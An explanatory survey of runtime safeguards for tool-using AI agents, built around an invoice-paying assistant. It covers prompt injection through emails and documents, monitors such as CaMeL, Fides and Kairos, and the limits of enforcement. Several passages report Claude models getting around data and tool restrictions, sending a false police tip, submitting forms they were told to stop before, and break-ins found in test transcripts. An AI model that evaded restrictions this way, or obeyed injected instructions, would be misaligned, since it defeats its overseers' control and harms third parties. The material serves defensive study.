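A policy written for one task can be much narrower than one that has to hold all year. If an accountant asks the assistant to pay a supplier's invoice for 3,200 euros, a program can turn the request into a policy that allows only one payment of that amount to that supplier. The check then refuses a payment to a different supplier with a similar name.

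The accounting system's signed grant is a policy of this kind, made from a person's approval. Other systems generate the policy with less human work. Zhou and Zhang describe Conseca, which derives policies from context that somebody has designated as trusted, and DRIFT, which plans a sequence of tool calls and limits on their arguments, and can revise both during the task. Task Shield instead checks whether an action contributes to the user's task. Zhou and Zhang point out that this tests whether the action is relevant, not whether it is authorised. For example, paying a supplier a week early may improve relations with the supplier even if nobody permitted the payment.

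The text from which a program derives the policy matters most. If the program reads the email about the new bank account, the sender influences the rule meant to stop the payment. If it reads only the accountant's request, it may lack facts that the assistant discovers later, such as the account number. Zhou and Zhang address this by distinguishing evidence that settles a choice within the grant from a request to enlarge the grant. In their example, the user permits a message to the contact at a partner firm. A trusted directory can establish that the contact is Alice. If a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob, following it would add a recipient, which only someone with the authority to add recipients can approve. Progent, another system in their survey, requires approval for any such expansion.

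A policy can also be too generous because the agent's plan is. Suppose the assistant has to add up a spreadsheet and plans to upload it to an online calculator. A system that grants whatever permissions the plan needs will allow the upload, although a local script would do the job without disclosing anything. Zhou and Zhang therefore propose choosing the plan by its permissions. If $A(\pi)$ is the set of permissions that plan $\pi$ requires and $G$ is the set available under the current grant, the agent should look for an adequate plan with

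$$A(\pi) \subseteq G,$$

and ask for more only if it finds none.

Someone still has to notice what the user implied but didn't state. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language and a monitor with a mathematically verified core. Its main example is an agent that may send the public part of a private report to Alice, once. An early version of the policy required that the text be classified as public and go to Alice's address, but unrelated public text met both conditions. The next version also required the text to come from the program that extracts the public fields, but that program could process a document other than the report. A further rule about the program's input excluded this. With both earlier versions, the monitor correctly enforced a policy that didn't match what the user meant, and no proof about the monitor could have revealed the gap.

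### Labels that record where a value came from

When injected text steers an agent, the resulting call often looks ordinary, but one of its arguments came from the wrong source. Provenance labels let a check detect this. For example, a firm can require that the account number in a payment come from its register. A number copied from an email then fails the check even if the email is plausible and contains no commands, because the result depends only on where the number came from.

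Fides, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), uses two kinds of label, each with a rule for combining values. An integrity label marks a value as trusted or untrusted, and anything computed from an untrusted value is also untrusted. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read a value. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document and Ben, Carl and Dora another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both. Before a tool call, Fides can check that the decision to make the call and the choice of recipient came from trusted data, and that everyone who will receive the content may read it. The body of a message may still include untrusted text.

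A language model complicates this, because nobody can determine which parts of its context influenced an answer. Once a model has read an untrusted email, everything it writes afterwards has to count as untrusted. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, therefore keeps such text away from the model that plans. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works, and for an invoice the steps would be as follows:

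1. A planning model receives only the accountant's request and writes a short program that reads the mail, extracts the supplier and the amount, looks up the account and calls `pay`.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When it needs something from the mail, a second model, which has no tools, reads the text and returns the value.
3. The interpreter attaches to each value a record of its sources and of who may read it.
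4. Before it calls `pay`, the interpreter runs a policy function on the arguments and their records, and the function allows or denies the call.

An instruction hidden in the mail can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never receives the mail. It can only change a value, and that value's label shows where the value came from. In Fides, the planner works step by step but receives the names of variables in place of untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several agents and preserves the labels when one agent passes a value, such as an account number, to another.

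On AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent and none with the label checks switched on. The result depends on correct labels. The researchers marked as untrusted every field that any attack in the benchmark uses, but a firm has no list of the places an attacker will choose.

The checks also blocked a lot of legitimate work. On the banking tasks, the ordinary agent completed 98.8% without checks and 37.5% with them. Fides raised the figure with checks to 52.5%. These results are for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and OpenAI's o1 did better overall. But Costa and colleagues say most of the failures they inspected were intended. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

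Invoices have the same difficulty. The amount comes from the supplier's email, so it is untrusted. The account comes from the register, but the assistant looked it up using a name from the email, and any value computed from untrusted data is also untrusted. Applied strictly, the rule would block every invoice, so the firm has to make exceptions, called endorsements. It could trust any account the register returns, whatever the source of the name, and accept an emailed amount if it matches a purchase order. A stranger could then influence which approved supplier gets paid, but could not change the account listed for that supplier.

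Fides offers a more general exception. An isolated model answers a yes-or-no question about the untrusted text, and the policy may let the planner act on the answer because a single bit is too little to contain new instructions. Zhou and Zhang object that the answer can still decide something important. If the question is whether a confidential draft is approved for release, "yes" is enough to cause the leak. Limiting the form of an answer doesn't give its source the authority to decide, so the method suits questions like "Does this email contain an invoice?" but not "Should the firm pay it?"

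The tracking can have gaps too. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that CaMeL can miss a dependence on a step that a program skipped, and that it does not track the loop that restarts failed runs. Costa and colleagues accept a related limit in Fides, where someone who can observe which tools an agent calls may infer something from the choice. These gaps mainly concern secrets, so they matter less to a firm that only wants to know where an account number came from.

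Garby and colleagues built an agent on a language and proved that labels follow every value in that language. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the agent, whose checks are always on, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. CaMeL completes half as many tasks when its checks are on. How much useful work is lost to provenance checks therefore depends partly on the system's design.

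Labels do not catch the use of one trusted value in place of another. If the assistant looks up the wrong supplier, the account it gets still comes from the register, so it is still labelled as trusted.

### Totals shared across agents and retries

CaMeL evaluates its policies one call at a time, as Nikolaou and colleagues point out, and so do the gates in the airline study. Some limits can be broken by several calls together even though no single call breaks them. Taneja and Weber note that their own gate classifies commands individually and can't detect a property that exists only across several commands.

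The daily limit of 5,000 euros per supplier is such a rule, so the gateway has to keep a running total, and keeping one is not enough if two payments can arrive at once. Suppose the firm runs two copies of the assistant, and each has a valid invoice for 3,000 euros from the same supplier:

| Step | First assistant's payment | Second assistant's payment | Recorded total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gateway reads the total | | 0 |
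| 2 | | The gateway reads the total | 0 |
| 3 | 0 + 3,000 is under 5,000, so the gateway forwards the order | | 0 |
| 4 | | 0 + 3,000 is under 5,000, so the gateway forwards the order | 0 |
| 5 | The gateway adds 3,000 | The gateway adds 3,000 | 6,000 |

Each comparison was correct when the gateway made it. The fault is the gap between reading the total and changing it. Zhou and Zhang say that checking what remains and reserving it must happen as one indivisible step. Let $S$ be the amount the firm has paid this supplier today, $R$ the amount it has reserved for payments in progress, and $x$ the new payment. The gateway allows the payment only if

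$$S + R + x \le 5{,}000,$$

and in the same step, before it processes any other request, it increases $R$ by $x$. The first assistant's payment makes $R$ equal to 3,000. For the second, the sum is 6,000, so the gateway refuses it. When the bank confirms a payment, its amount moves from $R$ to $S$.

The total has to be kept in one place. If each of the two assistants had its own gateway with a limit of 5,000 euros, together they could pay the supplier 10,000. Giving each a limit of 2,500 euros would prevent this, but it would block both invoices, including the one the firm could properly have paid.

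If the payment of 3,200 euros times out, the gateway has to keep the reservation until the bank reports what happened, because otherwise a retry would pass. An idempotency key helps if the program repeats the identical request. But Zhou and Zhang note that an agent may respond to a timeout by making a new plan, such as splitting the payment in two or using another tool, and the new requests won't carry the old key. The reservation would still block a second payment of 3,200 euros, which would exceed the limit, but it wouldn't block a payment of half that amount, 1,600 euros, which brings the sum to only 4,800. The gateway therefore also needs to record what it has paid or reserved for each invoice, and refuse any order that would take the total above the invoice's amount.

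Shivakumar and colleagues take a stricter approach in Agenra. The monitor deducts from the agent's quota before the tool runs and doesn't restore the deduction if the call fails. Retries therefore can't exceed the quota, but a payment the bank rejected outright also counts against it, and a person has to step in. Their proofs assume calls arrive one at a time, so a firm with several assistants would have to queue their calls first.

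Limits of this kind are easy to break when editing them. Suppose the assistant has one permission to pay supplier B once and another to pay supplier A once, and the monitor uses the first permission that fits. Someone widens the first permission to cover A as well, expecting this only to allow more. If the assistant now pays A first, that uses up the widened permission, and it can no longer pay B. It could also pay A twice, once under each permission. The example follows one by Shivakumar and colleagues, who built a tool that tests whether a changed policy still allows all the work the old one did. They tried it on 51 changes they wrote themselves, and it certified all 21 that preserved the work and none of the 30 that didn't. A change that preserves the work can still be unsafe. For example, raising a limit from one payment to two keeps every old task working but also permits a duplicate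 payment.

### A directory that returns a false account number

A compromised tool is harder to deal with than a mistake or an injected instruction, because a check may depend on the tool for its facts. Shivakumar and colleagues describe this problem in their own system, where the operator designates a directory as the source of an address. If the directory is compromised, it returns a false address and the monitor still follows its rule correctly. A "trusted" label records only the operator's decision to rely on a source, so it isn't evidence that the content is true.

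For the invoice assistant, it matters whether the fault is in the lookup tool or in the register. The table is for a setup in which the gateway and the accounting system read the register directly, and the provenance check accepts any account that `lookup_supplier` returned.

| What goes wrong | Fixed rule on payee, account and amount | Policy for this invoice | Provenance of the account | Shared daily total |
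|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model confuses two approved suppliers | Allows | Refuses | Allows | Allows |
| An email supplies a new account | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Allows |
| Two assistants each pay one supplier 3,000 euros | Allows | Allows, if both invoices are genuine | Allows | Refuses one |
| A tampered `lookup_supplier` returns a false account | Refuses | Refuses | Allows | Allows |
| The register itself contains a false account | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |

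The gateway catches the tampered lookup tool only because it has its own connection to the register. If it also used `lookup_supplier`, it would receive the same false number and find no mismatch.

No check in the table catches a false entry in the register, since each one either relies on the register or doesn't examine the account. But the daily total caps the loss at 5,000 euros per supplier per day. Agenra discards an address if the directory returns conflicting results during a task, which detects a record that changes midway but not one that was false from the start.

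To do better, the firm needs information from outside the register. The gateway could keep its own list of accounts the firm has paid before, and hold the first payment to any other account until a member of staff has phoned the supplier. This would catch a false entry for an existing supplier even if the attacker controlled the register, provided the phone number came from another record. A new supplier has no earlier payment to compare with, so its first invoice would always need a call.

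## Which rules can be enforced, and when the decision must be made

Most of the checks described so far allow or refuse a payment immediately, but a gateway that holds a payment until somebody has phoned the supplier postpones its decision. Some rules are impossible to enforce with an immediate decision, however good the check is. Computer scientists worked out which rules these are long before language models were used to pay invoices.

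### Safety properties

If each of the assistant's actions adds a line to a log, a rule is a safety property when every violation shows up at a definite line and nothing on later lines can put it right. "Pay no supplier more than 5,000 euros a day" is a safety property because the log shows the violation as soon as it contains the payment that takes the day's total past 5,000. A safety property need not involve danger, so a rule about the font in the assistant's emails could be one too.

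A runtime check can't enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a ledger entry", because no log, however long, can prove that the entry will never come. If an agent pays on Monday and hasn't made the entry by Friday, it hasn't broken the rule, since it may still make the entry the next week.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a mechanism that works by watching a program run and stopping it can enforce only safety properties. Basin et al. (2012) summarise this as two conditions. The sequence of actions must contain enough information to determine whether it complies, and a sequence that complies can't contain a violation at any earlier point. The rule "Pay only for goods that have arrived" fails the first condition if the log records payments but not deliveries. The ledger rule fails the second, because a later action can add an entry that was missing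 when the payment was made.

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can do more than stop the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed this in 2005 for edit automata, which can also suppress an action and insert it later. An edit automaton can enforce the ledger rule by holding the payment until the assistant proposes the entry, then sending both. If the assistant never proposes the entry, the payment never goes out. This works only if the payment can wait for the other action. It would fail if the rule required the supplier's receipt instead of a ledger entry, because the supplier wouldn't issue a receipt for money it hadn't received.

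### A theorem about irreversible tool calls

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a single-author preprint, applies this theory to checks on agents' tool calls. The check, which Ray calls a gate, has the history of effects so far and the proposed call. It decides before the call runs, and nobody can take the call back afterwards. Ray requires two things of it:

- It is sound, meaning that the resulting effects never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes.
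- It is transparent, meaning that it never blocks or changes anything in a sequence of actions that follows the rule.

Without the second requirement the problem would be trivial, since a gate that refuses everything is sound.

By the theorem, a deterministic gate can meet both requirements if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate's memory is sufficient to recognise which histories are still good. The memory consists of stored values and counters. The gate may also use the answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an account is on file. The theorem assumes these answers are always right.

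One half of the proof builds a gate that tracks the history of actions and refuses exactly those actions that would make the history break the rule. The gate is sound because a safety property can only be broken at a specific action, and transparent because a sequence that follows the rule never contains such an action.

The other half shows that only safety properties are enforceable. If a rule isn't a safety property, some infinite sequence of actions breaks it even though every finite prefix of that sequence could still continue in a permitted way. Suppose the agent proposes this sequence one action at a time. At each step, the same history and proposal also occur in some permitted sequence, so a transparent gate must allow the action. The gate therefore allows the whole forbidden sequence and isn't sound.

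Ray's proof, as written, has a small error at this last step. It counts effects as safe if no finite part of the history violates the rule. A forbidden sequence of this kind has no finite part that violates the rule, so it counts as safe and there is no contradiction. The argument works if soundness means that the whole sequence satisfies the rule, which seems to be what Ray intends. The conclusion then agrees with the older results.

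The gateway can enforce the daily payment cap because it keeps a running total and can check immediately whether the next payment would push that total over the cap. After a payment of 3,000 euros, the gateway refuses one of 2,500 and doesn't add it to the total, because a refused payment has no effect. It can then allow one of 2,000. The date has to come from a clock that the assistant can't influence, or the assistant could count today's payment toward tomorrow's cap.

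Such a gate can't enforce the ledger rule. When the assistant first calls `pay`, the gate must allow or refuse the payment. If it refuses, it has blocked the sequence "pay, then make the entry", which follows the rule. If it allows the payment and the assistant then stops, the money has gone and the entry is never made. A better model or a longer memory wouldn't help, because the gate needs information that doesn't exist yet. Ray also shows that choosing at random or substituting a different action doesn't help here.

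In practice, the firm can usually adopt a stricter rule that is a safety property, such as "make the ledger entry before paying". This forbids some harmless sequences, but few accountants would object. A deadline such as "make the entry within 24 hours" is less useful. Its violations show up at a definite time, but the gate can't prevent them by refusing an action. Basin et al. account for this by distinguishing actions that a mechanism can control from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time.

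Ray's other theoretical result is about whether a program can read the firm's rules and report whether they can ever refuse anything. Ray proves that no program can do this for every set of rules if the rules may use two counters that go down as well as up and can be tested for zero. A program can do it for caps, quotas and revoked permissions if the counters only go up and the rules compare each one with a fixed limit. Ray's proof that this is possible doesn't cover totals that fall when a payment fails, such as the gateway's reservations, though another method may still be able to analyse them.

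### Rules that depend on a judgement

"Never email personal data to anyone who isn't on the approved list" is a safety property. Looking up the recipient is easy, but deciding whether a text contains personal data takes judgement. Usually a classifier or a language model scores the text, and the check blocks any text that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks.

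To compare such checks, one can plot the lowest false-block rate that is possible at each miss rate β:

$$\mathrm{roc}(\beta)=\min\{\,P(\text{block}\mid\text{authorised}) : P(\text{allow}\mid\text{unauthorised})\le\beta\,\}.$$

The minimum is over all decision rules that use the same information. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, the best rule blocks an action when the information is sufficiently more likely to come from a violation than from a legitimate action. Therefore, no combination of judges can get below the curve if they all use the same information. To get below it, the firm has to give the judge new information, such as the purchase order.

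Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, of which 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 were attackers' goals. One setting of Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, missed 1% of the attackers' goals but blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks. When Ray asked for a statistical guarantee of at most 5% misses, the calibration method set every judge to block everything. This result reflects the small sample more than the judges' performance, because a 5% guarantee needs at least 19 known violations for calibration, and Ray split the 35 into halves, leaving at most 18. The instructions also came without any context, so the figures don't indicate how a judge would perform if it could also see, for example, the relevant invoice.

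Small miss rates add up over a long task. If a share *q* of the agent's actions are violations, and the check misses each with probability β independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets through in *H* actions is

$$1-(1-q\beta)^H.$$

With 1% violations, a 5% miss rate and 100 actions, that comes to about 4.9%.

Misses often aren't independent, though. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an outgoing text draws on two messages. A classifier puts the chance of being confidential at 45% for one message and 25% for the other. A check that applies a 50% threshold to each message separately lets the text out. But the chance that at least one message is confidential is 59% if the two are independent, and could be anywhere from 45% to 70% if they aren't. The paper's method computes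 an upper bound that holds whatever the correlation, and the check compares that bound with a single threshold for the whole task. This prevents the check from underestimating the risk but causes some extra false blocks.

The method assumes that attackers can't change the classifier's error rates, which is doubtful when the classifier reads text they wrote. In Ray's test, adding a short false claim of prior approval to the text raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. A threshold the firm set using ordinary emails therefore guarantees little about hostile ones.

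### What the agent does after a refusal

The curve also leaves out how the agent reacts to being blocked. Ray illustrates this with two hypothetical systems that behave identically as long as nothing is blocked. In both, one first action in ten is then a violation, and the second action is always legitimate. The judge can't tell which first actions are violations, so the check has to refuse all of them to let no violations through. In one system the agent then gives up, while in the other it tries something else, which is again a violation one time in ten, so the check has to refuse that too. On average, the check blocks 0.9 legitimate actions per task in the first system and 1.8 in the second. Recordings of the agents without a check are the same for both systems, so analyzing them can't reveal this difference.

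When a restriction blocks them, real agents sometimes try another way. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of behaviour by Claude models, two of which are ways of getting around a restriction on data or on a tool. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in the report as persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping.

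Ray also reran a small agent with a check switched on, for 949 episodes per condition. A strict check reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A more lenient check blocked 12% of calls and hardly changed task completion, but successful attacks fell only to 30, which could be chance. In a separate comparison of 389 matched episodes, the lenient check prevented 29 attacks, but 22 others succeeded only when it was on. Ray takes these 22 as proof that blocking changes what the agent does, but some may be variation between runs unless the agent's output was fully deterministic.

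A refusal can also help the agent complete the user's task, which agents often drop when they follow an injected instruction. When the monitor by Hempel and colleagues refuses an effect, it tells the agent that the effect didn't happen, that the rest of the task still stands, and that it should continue. On AgentDojo, the agent completed 69.5% of user tasks during attacks with the monitor and 59.8% without it. A firm can find out whether its agent's reaction is helpful or harmful only by running the agent with the check on.

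### Before, during and after

A check can decide at three moments:

| Moment | Evidence available | What a refusal achieves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the effect, at once | The history and the proposal | The effect never happens | Misses or false blocks when the evidence is thin |
| While something holds the effect | Also what the agent does next, and what anybody finds out meanwhile | The effect never happens outside | Delay, and later steps may need the real result |
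| After the effect | What actually happened | It may prevent a repetition, and sometimes somebody can repair the damage | The harm has begun |

Deciding at once is best when the monitor already has the facts it needs, as with the account number and the daily cap. Holding an action helps when an innocent action and the first step of an attack look alike. When the coding agent installs a hook from a setup guide, nothing about the file shows whether it's harmful. If the monitor holds the file until the agent's own commit runs the hook, the hook's attempt to send out a private key shows that it is.

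### How Kairos holds an effect

Kairos, the monitor by Hempel and colleagues, makes one of three decisions about every outgoing effect: release, refuse or defer. It works as follows:

1. If an explicit rule of the operator forbids the effect, Kairos refuses it.
2. Otherwise it looks at the values that steer the effect, such as the recipient, the destination or the command. If they all match values from trusted sources, and the destination may receive the data, Kairos releases the effect.
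3. It defers everything else. What happens next depends on the kind of effect.
4. For a file, Kairos writes the change to a separate layer that only the agent can see. The real folder stays as it was.
5. For a request that changes something elsewhere and whose reply the agent doesn't need, Kairos stalls the request and gives the agent a stand-in result, a made-up reply that lets it carry on.
6. For a request whose reply the agent does need, such as fetching a web page, holding is impossible, so Kairos has to get a decision before it sends the request.
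7. The agent continues, and Kairos groups the effects that follow with the one it is holding. It gets a decision on the whole group at the end of the task, or earlier if the agent makes another request that needs holding or tries to send out something that it derived from a stand-in result.
8. The decision comes from what Hempel and colleagues call an oracle, which can be a language model without tools or a person. The oracle gets the user's task, the policy, the held effects, the origin of their values and the events that led to them.
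9. If the oracle releases the effects, Kairos applies the file changes and sends the requests. If it refuses, Kairos discards them and informs the agent.

The notice at the end is necessary because Kairos can't reset the agent. The model's context still contains the stand-in result, so without the notice the agent would carry on as if the effect had taken place.

The oracle is the weak point because it reads untrusted text, and an email might sway its decision. Kairos limits the damage by letting the oracle decide only about deferred effects. The oracle can't overrule a refusal, and Kairos treats a crash or an unreadable answer as a refusal. For the invoice with the changed bank account, the second step would find that the account number came from an email, and Kairos would pass the decision to an oracle that reads the same email. The firm would do better to add a first-step rule that refuses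 any payment to an account outside the register.

Holding works better for some of the assistant's tasks than for others. The assistant can mark an invoice "checked" in a staged copy of the ledger. But if its next step needs the bank's reference number, a stand-in reply won't contain a real one.

### Results on AgentDojo

Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases, with GPT-4.1 as both agent and oracle:

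| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed during attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL with its policies on | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |
| Kairos, refusing everything it would defer | About the same as Kairos | 42.7% | 34.7% |

In the last two rows, refusing all uncertain effects stopped about as many attacks as deferring them, so on this benchmark the fixed policy provides the security. Deferring them to the oracle recovers the half of the useful work that refusing loses. Without attacks, the policy released 83% of effects by itself, and the oracle released all but one of the rest.

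The 2.4-point lead over the undefended agent is about two tasks out of 97 in a single run, so it isn't evidence that Kairos makes agents better at their work. Attack success also fell to between 1% and 3% with two open models as the agent. The results were worse on a benchmark of open-ended tasks, where the agent discovers what it has to do along the way. Attack success fell from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the share of tasks completed during attacks also fell, from 55.5% to 37.1%. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their success rate, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%. The figures for the undefended agent come from the benchmark's publication, not a new run.

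AgentDojo simulates its tools inside a program, so there was no virtual machine to monitor. An adapter translated each tool call into the kind of event Kairos would receive at a real boundary. The test therefore covers the policy, the holding and the oracle, but not the claim that nothing gets past the boundary. The adapter also had the tool's name and arguments, which are easier to write rules about than file operations and network requests.

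The overhead is small. Kairos added about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per request. The oracle increased the number of tokens by 17.7% without attacks and 33.6% with them. Waiting for a person to decide instead will take far longer.

Kairos can guarantee that no effect leaves without a decision, provided that the monitored channels are the only ones and the host machine and the monitor work correctly. It treats the connection to the company that runs the model as part of the agent, so it logs that traffic but lets it through, and the firm has to trust the company. Correct decisions also depend on the agent not deliberately disguising values, for example by encoding a secret. If it does, Kairos can still hold and refuse effects, but it may release the wrong ones.

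### When the facts change during a hold

A check can correctly approve an action and still release an unauthorised effect if something changes before the effect occurs. Engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Holding an action after approval tends to widen the gap. Suppose an accountant approves a payment at ten, the gateway holds it for a phone call, and the supplier cancels the invoice at noon. If the gateway sends the payment at two based on the earlier approval, the firm pays a cancelled invoice.

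Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, list the ways in which a decision can go stale. Evidence may expire, the situation or the policy may change, somebody may alter the action after the decision, or the approval may cover an earlier version of it. Their design, EBL-Core, therefore separates the decision from the authority to act:

1. A program evaluates one complete action, with every argument filled in, and records the decision together with the evidence, the policy versions and the time.
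2. If the record says "allow", another step may issue a grant that covers that action only.
3. When the agent's system uses the grant, a program checks the current conditions again. It then marks the grant as used in the same indivisible step, so that nobody can use it twice.

Wu and colleagues tested a small version for bank transfers. In each of 100 trials, 32 processes tried to use one grant simultaneously, and exactly one succeeded. They also had one process revoke a grant while another used it, and all 100 of these races ended in a permitted state. The researchers, who work for a security company, say the tests show only that the design can run. They didn't try to attack it.

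The recheck has to look at the original facts again. If the gateway checks only that the accountant's approval is genuine, the cancelled invoice will still be paid at two o'clock, because the approval is still genuine. The gateway also has to reserve the amount of a held payment against the daily limit, as it does for a payment that has timed out. Staged files have a similar problem. If a bookkeeper edits the ledger while the assistant's version is waiting, merging that version could overwrite her entry, so the program should first compare the ledger with the copy the assistant started from.

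Some time always passes between the gateway's check and the transfer. Even if the gateway sends the order a millisecond after checking everything, the bank may take minutes to execute it. Only the bank can combine the check and the transfer into a single step.

### Asking a person

A person is the obvious oracle for a payment to a new account, because a person can phone the supplier. The difficulty is the number of decisions. In Hempel and colleagues' tests without attacks, the policy deferred 17% of effects. If the invoice assistant had 300 effects a day and the same share needed a decision, somebody would have to make about 50 decisions, which would take most of an hour at a minute each.

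Worse, nearly all of the answers would be yes. The model acting as oracle refused only one effect across all runs without attacks. A person who approves 49 requests out of 50 will probably stop reading them carefully, and the fraudulent one will look much like the others. Hempel and colleagues didn't test human reviewers, so their results don't show how often a reviewer would miss it. Ray's theorem covers human approval only if the person always gives an answer that follows the rule.

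The oracle's load also grows during a long session. After the oracle releases an effect, Kairos still treats the values in it as untrusted, so the next effect with the same value needs another decision. Hempel and colleagues suggest letting one release cover later effects that send the same data to the same destination. This would reduce the number of decisions, but each one would authorise more effects.

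The firm has several other ways to reduce the number of approval requests. It can write more fixed rules, so that the gateway refuses clearly unacceptable effects and releases clearly acceptable ones without asking anybody. It can combine related effects into one request, as Kairos does. It can also reserve human approval for effects where a mistake would do serious harm. For example, it can require a phone call for a first payment to a new account but not for a ledger entry that the bookkeeper can correct next week.

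How the system presents a request also matters. Kairos describes the origin of each value in words, for example that an account number came from a certain file and not from the user. Hempel and colleagues chose this over a label such as "untrusted" because language models treat that label as a verdict. A human reviewer probably benefits from the same information, since "this account number comes from an email received today" gives the accountant a reason to call and check.

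A runtime check can sometimes make the decision before a person is involved. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier for its test environments that detects when a model aggressively probes the environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and then alerts a human. This is much safer than alerting someone while the agent carries on, and a false alarm ends only one test run. If the agent were handling a firm's payments, a false alarm would stop a legitimate job, so the trade-off is less favourable.

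### Undoing an effect

If mistakes were easy to undo, the firm could let the assistant act freely and correct them later. Several systems that Hempel and colleagues review take this approach. Some save a snapshot before a risky command, some define a compensating action for each tool, and others return the agent's program to an earlier checkpoint.

Restoring a snapshot works for files that only the agent uses, but in a shared ledger it also deletes any entries other people made after the snapshot was taken. A compensating action is a new effect that offsets the old one, such as a refund. A refund requires the cooperation of whoever received the money, which a fraudster won't give.

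Rollback can't undo a disclosure. If the assistant emails a customer list to a stranger, the firm can delete the message from its own outbox, but the stranger still has the list. Sometimes the firm can make the leaked information worthless, such as by replacing a password or bank token within minutes, and that is worth preparing for, but it can't replace a customer's medical history. A check must therefore allow or block a disclosure before the data leaves, and holding the data is the only way to gain time.

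Kairos holds effects inside the system until the decision is made, so undoing them only requires discarding a draft. After it releases them, it has no more power over them than any other system.

### Seventy-two days to find a false police tip

Deciding after the effect also assumes that somebody notices it. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide through a public website. Search Engine Journal reports that the model wrote that the sender recalled someone matching the description, although the page described no suspect. According to the police, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that Anthropic told the police only in the week of 9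 October, and that the police called the delay unacceptable.

The consequences were slight because the police system had marked the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it. Anthropic reports that the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. But the delay would have been the same if an officer had believed the tip.

The model's instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but they didn't mention submitting forms. In another test, the same model had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. An agent can't always tell which click is irreversible, but a monitor like Kairos wouldn't need to, because it defers any request addressed to a party that the policy doesn't name. The oracle might still have released the tip, and a form with several pages would need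 a decision on each page, because the server sends the next page only after it receives the previous one.

It can take even longer to find an incident. Anthropic's July review of about 141,000 transcripts found break-ins at three organisations, the earliest in April. The review missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company came across them in August while preparing material for METR, and they contained a fourth break-in from at least six months earlier, in January.

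Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and selected 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those, found the four known incidents again, and found no others of similar or greater severity. Finding the known incidents is some evidence that the search works, but it is little help in estimating how many unknown ones the search would miss. The Philadelphia tip was much less serious than a break-in, so it doesn't contradict the result.

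These searches were possible only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts. A firm with an invoice assistant can do a simpler check by comparing the bank statement with the approved invoices every evening. That would reveal a wrong payment within a day, when the bank may still be able to recover the money. It's also the practical way to apply the ledger rule, since finding a payment that still has no entry would prompt somebody to add one. Disclosures have no equivalent of a bank statement, so unless the firm logs what leaves its network, it may first hear about a leak from the person who received the data.

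## What a second layer adds

When nobody can undo an effect, a firm may want a second check in case the first one misses it. The usual argument is that miss rates multiply, so if one check misses 10% of unauthorised payments and another also misses 10%, only 1% should get past both.

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, work through the argument for an insurer's assistant. They assume that the model refuses 60% of the hostile instructions that users type in, that a classifier on the input stops 70%, and that a filter on the output stops 50%. The share that gets past all three is then

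$$0.4\times 0.3\times 0.5=0.06.$$

These rates are assumptions, not measurements. The calculation also needs three premises:

- Every unauthorised effect meets every layer.
- The firm knows how often each layer misses.
- The layers miss independently of each other.

### Effects that skip a layer, and miss rates that move

A layer adds little against attacks that avoid it. In the same example, if the hostile instruction is in a document that the assistant retrieves, the input classifier never receives it. In Darapaneni and colleagues' model, adding that classifier lowers the success rate of such attacks only from 80% to 76%. A request for a document that the user isn't allowed to read passes all three layers every time, and only access control on the documents stops it.

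The invoice assistant has the same problem with scripts. Suppose a hook on `pay` and a gateway each miss 10% of the bad payments they examine, but 20% of bad payments come from a script that never triggers the hook. The hook then misses 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28%, of all bad payments. Even if the misses are otherwise independent, the two checks together miss 2.8%, almost three times the 1% expected from multiplying the two 10% rates.

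Miss rates are also hard to know, because they depend on what the layer has to catch. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards around a chat model against several kinds of attack. One filter, at a single setting, blocked every prompt from one kind of attack and none from another. An average of the two results would mislead a firm that didn't know which attack to expect.

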